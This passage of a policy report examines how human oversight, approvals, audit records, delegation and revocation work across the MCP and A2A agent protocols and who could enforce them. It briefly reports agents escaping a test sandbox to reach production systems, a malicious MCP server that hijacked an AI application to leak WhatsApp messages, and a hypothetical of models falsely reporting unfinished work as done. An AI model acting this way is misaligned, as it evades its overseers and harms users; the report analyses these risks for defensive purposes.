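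A2A doesn't define what an approval means. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, quotes a working draft that leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The draft says agents must not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task, but an agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension can set a different rule. Two companies could therefore both follow A2A and disagree about whether a manager's approval covered a second payment attempt.

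### Records that stay with each company

MCP has a logging feature that lets servers send log messages to the client. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026, though it still works for now. They recommend that servers write to their own logs or use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for following requests through software. The deprecated feature is a weak audit trail because the server chooses what to report and nothing prevents the messages from being changed later.

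The same release documents standard names for tracing data, according to Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each program that handles a request can copy the request's tracing identifier into its own log, so an investigator who obtains all the logs can match the entries. But the identifier doesn't record what happened, and MCP doesn't require anyone to keep logs or share them.

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends that agents log task identifiers, take part in tracing and audit significant events. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional Traceability extension that is already in use. A2A clients can also request a task's message history, but the server may return fewer messages than requested.

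In version 0.3 of A2A, an agent could declare that it kept a history of a task's states, but the protocol had no way to store or retrieve that history. A2A Protocol explains that the maintainers removed the declaration in version 1.0 because it was misleading, and that they may bring it back with a working implementation.

Better audit records may take a while to reach MCP. Dumbris (2026), in *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps*, reports that an earlier roadmap listed audit trails as a gap, which the maintainers planned to address through extensions and a working group instead of the core protocol. None of the five priority areas in the November 2026 roadmap is specifically about audit trails.

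### When nobody is at the browser

MCP's login works well when the user is present to approve a request in a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) point out in *The New MCP Roadmap* that requests increasingly come from programs in the cloud, which may be acting for someone who isn't there or handing part of the work to another agent.

Suppose the travel agency's agent finds a better room at three in the morning and needs access to the traveller's hotel account. It can't log in as the traveller. If the assistant lent the agency its own token, the agency could do everything the assistant can, and the hotel would see only the assistant's name. According to the November roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. These work without a person present, but anyone who steals them can use them, and they don't show which agent made a call.

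Under the older OAuth method, a company has to register each of its agents with each partner, so ten agents and twenty partners would require 200 registrations. Client metadata documents, now the preferred method in MCP, remove most of that work, but they identify the calling application, not the person or agent it is working for.

To delegate safely, the agency would need a token that names the traveller, the assistant and the agency, and permits one change to one booking. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet, but it gives an example of one for restarting a server. The example token specifies the person, the two agents in the chain, the task, the permitted action and an expiry time. It also contains the fingerprint of a cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the token couldn't use it without the key.

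MCP's roadmap plans to build on existing standards for this purpose.

| Planned standard | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | A caller proves that it holds the key tied to its token |
| Workload Identity Federation | A cloud platform vouches for a program, which then needs no pasted key |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) | A company's login system vouches for its user to another service's login server |
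| OAuth token exchange | An agent exchanges its token for a narrower one to use in delegated work |

The maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking, not a firm commitment. In mid-November 2026, the working group on agent identity was still forming. The next MCP release had moved from December to March 2027, but much of this work will probably still miss the release's January deadline for proposals.

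Outside groups have made their own proposals. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) would wrap each MCP message in a signed envelope with proof of the agent's identity. This wouldn't change the core protocol, but both ends would need software that understands the envelope. The draft was due to expire in September 2026. For A2A, DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes verifiable credentials, signed statements that an agent can show to others. A regulator could use one to confirm that a travel agency holds a licence.

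### Stopping work and withdrawing permission

An A2A client can ask an agent to cancel a task, but under the specification the request may fail, for example because the agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage. The sample agent in *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, answers every cancel request with the error "cancel not supported". The sample is meant for testing compatibility, so it isn't evidence of how commercial agents behave, but developers often start from samples. The rules for cancel requests also don't require an agent to cancel work it has passed to others.

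MCP's July 2026 release moved long-running tasks out of the core protocol into an optional extension. The redesign also removed the request that listed existing tasks, so an assistant that loses a task's identifier can no longer find that task through MCP. A2A has kept its list request. Model Context Protocol warns that MCP now has several ways to handle unfinished work, and that these might end up with no common way to cancel it.

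Stopping a task doesn't withdraw the permissions it relied on. Suppose the hotel's server also books airport transfers, and the traveller once followed a link to give the server access to their account with a taxi company. The server keeps the token for that account and must never show it to the assistant. If the traveller later disconnects the assistant from the hotel, the hotel may still have access to the taxi account until someone revokes that access too.

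Revocation can be quick within one organisation. AGNTCY's software checks an administrator's rules each time an agent calls a tool, so a change takes effect on the next call. Across organisations, each party would have to pass the revocation on. *A2A Protocol*, an online reference page, describes a proposal to A2A's maintainers in which revoking one permission would automatically revoke every permission derived from it. The maintainers had not accepted the proposal by mid-2026.

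### Is human oversight missing from the protocols?

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five protocols against six requirements. The protocols are MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. For each protocol, the paper rates each requirement as supported, partial or absent.

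| Requirement | Protocols with a partial rating | Is it a form of human oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members of a group | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 | Partly, since removal can limit an agent |
| Structured debate between agents | ACP | No |
| Voting | None | No |
| Keeping a record of minority views | None | Only as part of an audit record |
| Passing decisions to a human | None | Yes |
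| Records that allow others to reconstruct a decision | MCP, ERC-8004 | Yes |

Of the 30 ratings, 24 were "absent", six were "partial" and none was "supported". These totals are a poor measure of human oversight. Kang and Diponegoro asked whether groups of agents could govern themselves, so debate and voting were relevant to their question. But an employer can supervise a purchasing agent closely without letting agents vote.

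They also counted only what each protocol itself contains, though they acknowledge that governance can work without being built into a protocol. For example, a company could block large payments at its gateway, but this would not improve any of the ratings.

Kang and Diponegoro's finding that no protocol can pass decisions to a human depends on a strict reading, which requires both a mechanism for doing so and conditions that trigger it. They classify MCP's questions as ordinary requests for user input and find no mechanism in A2A. Yet A2A's specification explicitly mentions human approval and lets agents pass the request up a chain. Version 0.3 already had the pause used for this, a state called "auth-required". By their own criteria, A2A deserves a "partial", and there is a good case for giving MCP one too. They are right that neither protocol specifies the conditions, such as a price above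 which a person must decide.

MCP's partial rating for audit records is now less well supported. Kang and Diponegoro based it partly on sessions, which MCP's maintainers removed in July, a month after the cut-off for the analysis. The new tracing identifiers make records easier to connect but don't show whether someone has altered them.

The paper also states that nobody had proposed or implemented a governance extension for A2A. This is too broad if governance includes human oversight. A2A Protocol's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), an experimental specification for authorising an agent's actions during a task, had been in A2A's own project space since 14 May. In the same month, APOA (2026) offered an add-on for A2A with limited delegation tokens and audit trails. Neither is part of the A2A standard, so developers have no shared design.

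### How much A2A changed in version 1.0

A2A's maintainers were able to change the whole message format in March 2026, less than a year after Google released the protocol. They renamed the operations and every task state, so "working" became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. They also merged the separate formats for text, files and data into one and removed the label that older programs used to tell them apart. Ghumare writes that this broke every program that read version 0.3 messages. In the description of their talk at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026), two maintainers called the breaking changes unavoidable.

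Some of the changes improved security. Version 1.0 dropped two outdated OAuth login methods that could expose tokens or passwords, and it lets an agent declare that callers must use PKCE, which protects against stolen login codes.

But signatures on agent cards remain optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card. Version 1.0 would have been a convenient time to make signing compulsory, since developers had to rewrite their code for it anyway. However, every agent operator would then have had to manage signing keys, which might have slowed the move to 1.0.

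Another incompatible change to the format on this scale would be harder to justify, because the maintainers presented 1.0 in their talk as the first version that organisations could commit to with confidence. New oversight features are therefore more likely to be added as extensions.

A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* explains that extensions are off by default and that agents can ignore any they don't support. An agent can declare an extension compulsory, and should then reject clients that don't use it. The guide recommends doing this only for essential functions, such as message signing. Despite its name, the Secure Passport extension supplies context for personalisation, not proof of identity.

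### One purchase through three companies

Suppose an employer needs 40 hotel rooms for a conference and will pay up to 12,000 euros. The employer's assistant sends the job over A2A to a travel agency's agent, which passes it to a hotel chain's agent. That agent calls a tool named `book_rooms` on the hotel chain's MCP server. All three companies have identified each other correctly, and the employer sends its traffic through a gateway.

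The gateway can read the employer's message to the agency and the agency's replies. It can block agencies that aren't on an approved list, hold the request until a manager approves it, and keep a copy of everything that passes through. Lin (2026) notes in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that A2A leaves it to operators to check credentials and decide which agents to trust.

A gateway can also add an approval step that an agent lacks. MuleSoft, which sells gateway software, documents a rule that puts an A2A task into the "auth-required" state whenever a request lacks a second token.

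The call to `book_rooms` happens at the hotel chain, so it doesn't pass through the employer's gateway. The message to the agency does, but the gateway can't reliably identify the requested action from it. Unlike an MCP request, an A2A request doesn't name a tool, and the agency's agent works out what to do from ordinary text. The gateway has to allow or block the agency as a whole, or use software that interprets the message and may get it wrong.

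AGNTCY proposes an extension, not yet built, in which the employer's assistant would state the action it wants, such as booking rooms at one hotel. The agency could then reject anything outside that statement. The statement must only narrow what the assistant may already do, because otherwise the assistant could give itself new powers by declaring them.

Now suppose the hotel offers only a non-refundable rate. The hotel's agent can pause and ask for approval, but the manager will see the question only if the agency passes it on. A2A also lets the agency answer the question itself.

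| Function | What the employer can do alone | What needs the other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Require a manager's consent before the request leaves | The hotel's agent must ask about the rate, and the agency must pass the question on |
| Permission limits | Supply a payment card with a limit of 12,000 euros | The hotel's server must check that the booking matches the manager's approval |
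| Records | Keep the request and all replies | All three must keep matching records and share them |
| Revocation | Cancel the card and any token it issued | The agency must revoke any access it gave the hotel |
| Stopping | Ask the agency to cancel | The agency must ask the hotel's agent, which must stop before it books |

The employer benefits from its own controls immediately, even if few other companies have them. The payment limit is especially useful because it caps the loss even if the employer never learns which tool the hotel's agent used. But it would not prevent the agent from spending 12,000 euros on the wrong rooms.

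A complete record of the purchase requires usable records from every company, including the least careful. If, for illustration, each of the three companies independently kept usable records for 90% of its tasks, about 73% of purchases would have a complete trail (0.9³). The employer would also need the right to see the other companies' records, which a shared task identifier doesn't provide.

### Bad decisions with good paperwork

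An agent can prove its identity, stay within its permissions and leave a complete log while still behaving badly. Suppose a developer offers two models, one that cheats on 1% of its tasks and another that cheats on 50%, for instance by reporting unfinished work as finished. Either model could run an agent with a valid token, and a hotel that verified the developer's identity would still not know which rate to expect. A log would help the hotel find the cheating afterwards if it recorded the relevant actions and someone examined them.

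Human approval has a similar weakness, because people can agree without reading. An MCP server receives the same "accept" whether a manager checked the price or just pressed OK. If an assistant asked 60 questions a day and each took 20 seconds to check properly, the manager would need 20 minutes a day and would probably start approving them without reading. Google avoided this problem in Chrome by waiting until unencrypted sites were rare before warning users about them. An assistant could similarly limit its questions to actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

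Even careful approvers depend on what the agent tells them. When an A2A agent pauses a task, it normally explains the reason in its own words and might leave out, for example, that a booking is non-refundable. AGNTCY's design would show the approver the original goal and the specific action the agent proposes. A server could check that the action matches the approval, but not whether it serves the goal, which is written in ordinary language.

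An agent may also get around the controls. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI evaluation in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment. They gained internet access and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A gateway can't block or record traffic that doesn't pass through it, so the employer also has to close every other route from the agent to the internet.

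## Who could require oversight of agents: foundations, platforms, buyers and governments

An employer can control its own agents, but it can't make a travel agency keep records or a hotel ask before charging a card. Google could set terms for bulk email senders because so many of their recipients used Gmail. Nobody has that much power over AI agents yet, though several parties have some.

### The foundation that holds both protocols

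Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The foundation hosts MCP, A2A and agentgateway, software that routes agents' traffic and applies an organisation's rules to it.

Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members in October. Their dues help to fund it, and the higher levels come with more influence. Agentic AI Foundation lists these prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

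| Level | Dues | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by company size | Can join working groups and nominate committee members |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | No vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation limits Platinum membership to eight companies, and all eight places are taken. An AWS employee chairs the board and a Google employee is its treasurer, according to the foundation's *Governing Board*. When the foundation launched, Melvin Carvalho called it a "pay for access model" in an exchange reproduced in Cornejo's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

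Board members can't buy changes to MCP, however. The board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project controls its own technical direction. According to Model Context Protocol, anyone can propose a change to MCP, a group of core maintainers votes on it, and two lead maintainers can veto the result. Maintainer seats belong to individuals, not their employers, but both lead maintainers work at Anthropic (McDaniel, 2026). The core group also includes engineers from competing companies, such as Clare Liguori of AWS, who joined in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

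These maintainers could write a compulsory approval step into MCP, but they couldn't make anyone use it. The official test suite grades only the project's own libraries, and a library that fails is placed in a lower tier. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires Tier 1 libraries to pass every required test and Tier 2 libraries to pass 80%, and it sets no minimum for Tier 3. The official PHP library was in Tier 3 in August 2026. When acting as a client, it failed 38 of 39 scored authorization tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. Its developers had disclosed these gaps, and people could still download and use it.

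The grades also don't depend on extensions, so if the maintainers added an audit trail as an extension, a library could leave it out and still get the top grade. Libraries from outside the project aren't graded. The foundation's MCP certification tests people's knowledge rather than software (Agentic AI Foundation).

The foundation's technical committee also sets the entry requirements for new projects, so it could demand oversight features from the next protocol that applies, but MCP and A2A are already members. A foundation can also allow only software that passes its tests to use a protocol's name. MCP's governance document sets no such condition, and even if it did, a company that built a server for its own staff might not care about the name.

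### Companies that agents have to go through

Other companies can refuse service, which gives them more direct power than the foundation has. Their incentives are mixed, because each would lose some business by being strict.

| Party | What it could require | Why it might | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI applications | A login and clear labels for risky actions on every server | Users blame the application for costly mistakes | Extra questions annoy users, and fewer services qualify |
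| Library maintainers | A valid token for every call unless a developer turns this off | Fewer security emergencies | Developers may stay on the old release |
| Cloud providers | A login for every agent or server they host | They sell security and monitoring tools | Customers can move to another host |
| App directories | Proof that a server passed a security review | A bad listing damages the directory's reputation | A smaller directory attracts fewer users |
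| Content networks | A signature from every agent that visits a site | They sell tools for controlling automated visitors | They may block visitors their customers want |
| Card networks | Proof that a person approved a purchase | Fewer disputed payments | Fewer purchases, and so less fee income |

The makers of AI applications can add a feature quickly when it attracts users. In January 2026 the MCP project launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server show charts and forms inside a conversation. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and two other applications had added support by late February. By contrast, elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question, took about 17 months to become generally available in Claude. The comparison is a little unfair, since MCP Apps built on two earlier projects and elicitation needed other technical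 changes. Still, a handful of companies could probably get an oversight feature to most users within months if they wanted to.

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, already sets a firm condition on what phone assistants can do in the app. It is connecting WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers so that people can ask them to send messages and start calls. Huawei uses A2A to connect its assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps. Requests to WeChat need "dual authorization", according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), which announced the arrangement in August. The announcement doesn't explain who gives the two authorizations. Tencent can insist on them because phone makers have no substitute for WeChat if they want their assistants to reach its users.

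Cloud providers have less need to be strict. The same announcement describes how Google Cloud, Microsoft and AWS let customers build and host A2A agents, but it mentions no oversight function that customers must turn on. A cloud provider could start by requiring a login by default on new servers and letting customers remove it, much as Luckie and colleagues suggested for filtering in network equipment.

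Directories have narrower power. A directory can refuse to list a hotel's server, but many applications still let the traveller enter the server's address by hand. A rule for listings therefore works best if the application also warns about unlisted servers or refuses to connect to them. Such a rule would cover the servers that ordinary users find most easily, but not those that developers install themselves.

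### Websites that ask agents for a signature

Websites have begun to ask agents to identify themselves through Web Bot Auth, a method described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, which the website uses to fetch the public keys and verify the signature. A site can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signed one. No prior arrangement is necessary, so even a small developer can take part.

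As with email, a valid signature doesn't show that the sender is honest, and a dishonest operator can switch to a new address.

An agent may also sign only the site's name and a period of validity, for which Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. Anyone who obtains such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. An agent can prevent much of this reuse by signing more of the request, but the draft standard doesn't require it to.

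The content network Cloudflare accepted these signatures long before they were close to being a standard. Crawlbase (2026), from a company that sells web crawling services, dates this to 1 July 2025. On the same day, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and testing a system that lets sites charge them. Operators must apply through a form to join Cloudflare's list of signed agents, and Cloudflare recognises listed agents by their signatures. Its business customers can then allow or block those agents as a group.

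A blog guide, *web-bot-auth*, reports that AWS and the hosting company Vercel also verify signatures, and that OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent. The IETF working group writing the standard is behind schedule. It planned to submit the main specification for approval by April 2026, but published its first official draft only in September. As with DMARC, a large company was using the method before the standard was ready.

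Web Bot Auth doesn't yet help with MCP or A2A. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, limits the work to websites meant mainly for human visitors and excludes interfaces between programs, so it covers an assistant that opens the hotel's ordinary website but not one that calls the hotel's MCP server.

Someone could adapt the method to remote MCP calls, which also travel over HTTP. The main difficulty is that an MCP call carries its details in the body of the request, which these signatures don't cover by default. MCP's July 2026 version repeats the tool's name in a header, so an assistant could sign the name `change_booking`. To protect the booking number and the new date as well, it would have to add and sign a digest (a fingerprint) of the body.

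### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Card networks could change behaviour without writing a technical standard, by deciding who bears the loss from a disputed purchase. Suppose a hotel takes 1,000 bookings from agents at 200 euros each, and customers successfully dispute 1% of them. If the hotel has to refund those customers, it loses 2,000 euros. The network could instead move the loss to the customer's bank whenever the hotel holds signed proof that the customer approved the price. The hotel would then avoid losing up to 2,000 euros by demanding that proof, and the bank would have a reason to check that the approval was real.

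The hotel would benefit even if no other hotel did the same, but it would need assistants that can supply the proof. The rule would also apply automatically whenever a customer disputed a payment, unlike a notice or an industry pledge.

Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), according to the Agentic AI Foundation's August announcement. The shopper's and merchant's agents use A2A to discuss products and prices, and AP2 handles payment authorization. But proof of authorization doesn't settle who should pay if the agent misunderstood the request, or if the customer approved a booking without noticing that it was non-refundable. The card network, a contract or the law has to determine that.

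A liability rule would also leave out much of what agents do. An agent that deletes a file or sends a private document to the wrong person may cause serious harm without making a payment.

### Guidance, purchasing and law

Governments have begun to address agents, mostly through advice.

| Measure | Date | Binding? | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | No | Industry, standards bodies and open-source protocol projects |
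| NSA guidance on MCP | May 2026 | No | Organisations that use MCP and developers who build with it |
| EU AI Act, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 | Yes | Companies that supply or use those systems |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems inside products | From 2 August 2028 | Yes | Companies that supply or use those systems |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research into agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The initiative's first outputs were consultations. Comments on securing agents were due by 9 March, and comments on a paper about agent identity by 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). By October,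 NIST had also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a non-voting Associate.

The National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) goes into more detail. It criticises MCP for leaving login optional, setting no rules for how tokens expire, and letting developers decide what to log. It also points out that a server can change what it does after a user has approved it. In one demonstration, researchers built a malicious server that looked harmless when installed and changed its instructions after its second use. The server then got the user's AI application to hand over WhatsApp messages from another, trusted server.

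The NSA recommends that organisations log every tool call with its exact inputs and the identities involved, sign sensitive messages, and scan their networks for unprotected servers. Some of the guidance's criticisms concern sessions, which MCP's maintainers removed two months after it came out, but its points about optional login and weak logging still apply. The guidance has no deadline or penalty, whereas the 2017 order on DMARC gave US agencies a year to reach full enforcement.

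Advice can still become a condition of sale, and Pillsbury expects NIST's standards to influence government purchasing and financial supervision. Private buyers could act sooner. American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Royal Bank of Canada are Gold members of the foundation, and a bank could refuse to buy an agent that can't produce a record of its actions. Banks have a strong reason to do this because they would have to explain a bad transfer to their customers and regulators. But each demand raises the price and reduces the number of suppliers. If every bank asked for a different kind of record, suppliers would have to build each one separately, so a shared standard would help both banks and suppliers.

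The European Union's AI Act is the only measure in the table that creates legal duties. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must build them to record events automatically and to let people oversee and interrupt them. Organisations that use these systems must put competent people in charge of that oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit assessment, so these duties would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but would not normally apply to an assistant that moves hotel bookings.

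For stand-alone systems, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

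The duties apply to AI systems, not to the protocols that connect them. An employer could comply by adding its own logs and approval steps without any change to MCP. But if its hiring agent relies on tools from other companies, the employer may need those companies' records to reconstruct a decision. It would have a legal reason to require record-keeping in its contracts with them, and they might ask MCP's maintainers for a common format. The maintainers have two releases scheduled before December 2027.

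The binding law therefore doesn't cover the protocols, and the NIST programme that does has no power to require anything. That may be sensible while the protocols are changing so quickly, since a law that required a particular login method in early 2025 might already be out of date. But governments can't be counted on to close the gaps between companies soon.

### Many standards bodies, or too many?

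Several organisations are writing the rules that oversight of agents would depend on. The IETF maintains OAuth, the basis of MCP's login. The OpenID Foundation develops the credential standard behind an optional A2A extension for approving actions, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops web standards. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) also lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS and the ITU-T among the bodies working in this area.

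She found less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than one might expect. Within the IETF, for example, the AI Preferences (AIPREF) group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may train on their content, while a separate group, Web Bot Auth, handles identifying the crawlers that visit them. MCP's maintainers likewise plan to use existing OAuth standards for delegation instead of inventing their own. On this reading, specialists are each solving a problem they understand, and protocol developers can combine the results.

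Each group also leaves something out, which supports a less favourable reading. Web Bot Auth excludes the identity of the person behind an agent, and Meunier and Major's draft also excludes authorization and delegation. A2A doesn't define what an approval covers. If a traveller's assistant hires a travel agency's agent, which then books a hotel, no single standard provides a way to show that the traveller agreed to the final price.

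Several groups are interested in that problem, which may also slow progress. The Agentic AI Foundation has a working group on identity and trust, MCP has been forming another on agent identity, and the NIST paper discusses related issues. The foundation's group sends its proposals to the board and the technical committee, neither of which can change MCP. A good proposal would still have to go through MCP's own process and then A2A's.

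The first reading fits the building blocks better, because the groups seem to reuse each other's work, while the second fits the places where those blocks have to join. Duplication is easy to notice because two groups publish rival documents, but a gap may go unnoticed until a company tries to trace a purchase across three other companies and finds that their records don't match.

### Gatekeepers can also exclude and watch

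A company strong enough to impose oversight could use the same power against competitors. For example, a content network that also sells an AI assistant could approve its own assistant immediately and take months to review a rival's, which would look untrustworthy on thousands of websites in the meantime. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are useful but objects that Cloudflare's version makes the company the "arbiter and on-ramp" for agents.

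Supporters can reply that the standard is open, since any developer can publish a key without Cloudflare's permission and any website can verify it. Under its IETF charter, the working group must also address effects on the openness of the web and avoid creating bottlenecks. These points address the objection to the signature, but the objection to the list remains, because a small developer can sign every request correctly and still be missing from the directory that thousands of sites rely on.

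The same concern applies to the protocols. McDaniel reports a warning from the foundation's conference that whoever controls a protocol for agents' purchases could control a valuable point of access. Shared governance makes it harder for one company to take such control openly. MCP's licence also lets anyone publish a modified version if the maintainers abuse their position, though that version would start without MCP's users. Neither protection stops a company from favouring its own products in its own directory.

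Signatures can also make agents easier to track. If millions of people use an assistant that signs with its provider's key, a website can identify the company that sent a request but not the person. If someone runs a private agent with its own key, a site can link all of that agent's visits, and a content network that verifies signatures for many sites could follow it from one to the next.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to reduce both problems. An agent registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets certain conditions, such as belonging to a registered company. The agent can then prove to a website that some anchor has approved it without revealing which agent it is. The site can limit how many requests each agent makes, but it can't single out a rival's agent or connect one visit to the next. The draft is early and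 has had little security analysis.

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that if agents were anonymous, sites could not audit an individual agent's behaviour or ban it. That may be acceptable for an agent that only reads public pages. Anonymity would make little sense for a booking change, where the hotel already has to know whose account is involved and may later need to find out which agent made a mistake. Websites could reasonably accept anonymous agents for reading and require identified ones for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

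The proposal also relies on gatekeepers, since anchors could turn developers away at registration. Rescorla and Barnes want agents to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors. But if most websites relied on the same two or three, a rejected developer would have few other places to apply.

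## What the cases share, and where agents differ

If most websites came to rely on two or three anchors, those anchors could set terms for agents much as Google did for bulk email. Parties with that kind of power sped up some of the earlier retrofits, but other factors also mattered. The table compares the five older cases with authorization in MCP. "Wide use" means about half of the routes, names, domains, page loads, calls or servers have the safeguard. "Enforcement" means a large party refuses traffic that lacks it, or at least warns people about it.

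| Case | Benefit to a lone adopter | Needs both ends? | Cost of an error | Gatekeeper | Legal mandate | Years from standard to wide use | Years to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing (RPKI) | Low until large carriers check | Yes, but a carrier can check for others | A network loses contact | Partly: large carriers | US agencies only | 11 | None for unsigned routes |
| Domain names (DNSSEC) | Low | Yes, but a resolver can check for many users | A site goes offline | None for signing | US agencies only | Not reached after 21 | None for unsigned names |
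| Email (DMARC) | High for a much-forged domain | Yes | Genuine mail goes missing | Large mailbox providers | US agencies only | 14, among popular domains | 12, for bulk senders |
| Web encryption (HTTPS) | High | Yes, but browsers were ready | Visitors see a warning | Browser makers | US agencies only | Over 20 | About 30 |
| Caller ID (STIR/SHAKEN) | Low, and sometimes a loss | Yes, and every network in between | A wanted call gets blocked | No company | US phone companies | 7 to 8 | Only proposed, after 8 |
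| MCP authorization (OAuth) | High for a server with real data | Yes, but popular assistants were ready | A user can't connect | None yet | None | 30% of servers after 14 months | None across the protocol |

How long adoption took depends heavily on where the count starts. HTTPS took more than 20 years to reach half of page loads, which makes web encryption look slower than routing, but most of the rise came within about five years of the first free, automatic certificates. The DNSSEC count starts in 2005 because earlier versions were impractical, and the DMARC count starts with the first version in 2012. Counting from DMARC's publication in 2015 would shorten both of its figures by three years.

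### How well the adoption model fits

In the adoption model, a party adopts a safeguard when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Some of the benefit comes from adopting it alone, and the rest grows as others adopt it. Web encryption (HTTPS) and DNSSEC fit this model well. Website owners got nearly the full benefit of HTTPS without waiting for anyone else, and they switched once certificates were free. Domain owners gained little from signing with DNSSEC and risked taking their own sites offline, so few signed.

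The model fits routing only if adoption is measured by how much of the internet the adopters cover, rather than by how many there are. About 5% of networks check routes themselves. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a network that signs would get a benefit of 2.8 (2 + 16 × 0.05) at a cost of 10, so no network should sign. But invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because the networks that check include many of the largest. If checking effectively covers two thirds of the internet, the benefit rises to 12.7 and signing is worthwhile.

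The model can't explain why many networks block forged source addresses, and it leaves out the old phone networks that remove signatures from calls between two companies that both support signing.

It also treats adoption as a yes or no choice, but people can do the visible part of what a rule demands and skip the rest. Many domain owners met Google's rule with a DMARC policy that blocks nothing, some phone companies gave robocallers their top grade, and all 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth had a login flaw.

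Finally, in the model, each party decides for itself. But the biggest jumps happened when one organisation acted for many others, as China's registry and web hosting companies did, or set terms for them, as Google did for bulk senders.

Even that pattern rests on a non-random sample of six cases. All six were used widely enough for researchers to measure them, which leaves out safeguards that hardly anyone used, such as BGPsec. The cases are also not independent, since Google influenced both email and web encryption. The first five columns of the table, reduced to yes or no, allow 32 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six.

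The causes are therefore hard to separate. Web encryption had a strong gatekeeper, a large benefit for anyone who adopted it alone, and a sudden fall in cost, all at about the same time. Caller ID is the only case with a general legal mandate, so its mediocre result could reflect the limits of mandates or the age of the phone network.

Past failures are also a poor guide to whether later attempts will succeed. In 2019 APNIC published the view that every effort to secure BGP had failed and that later proposals seemed doomed to fail too. Five years later, most IPv4 routes had valid records.

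### Why agent protocols may be easier to change

MCP was 20 months old when its maintainers replaced the way every request works, and A2A was 11 months old when its maintainers changed its whole message format. But a protocol can't always be changed just because it is young. Engineers began trying to secure BGP soon after it appeared, but according to APNIC, network operators were unwilling to bear the extra cost.

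Another advantage of MCP is that a few organisations can update many servers at once. These include the maintainers of the official libraries and companies that host servers for others. Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes two of these hosts: Manufact, which runs thousands of MCP servers, and Cloudflare, which let customers run servers on the July version from the day it came out. If hosts like these turned on a safeguard by default, they could do for MCP what WordPress.com and Shopify did for HTTPS, though they couldn't update the servers on people's own computers.

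AI may also make it much cheaper to update old software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a test of this on Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. Sumner used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. Some copies translated the code while others checked the translation for mistakes. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. The rewrite introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed.

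Anthropic owns Bun, so it has an interest in the story. But Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the Rust version of Bun inside a regular copy of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and concluded that it was already running on millions of devices. Willison also quotes the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, who argues that programming languages lock projects in less and less.

The rewrite cost about 31 cents a line. At that rate, updating an MCP server of 2,000 lines would cost around $600, and prices for AI work have been falling.

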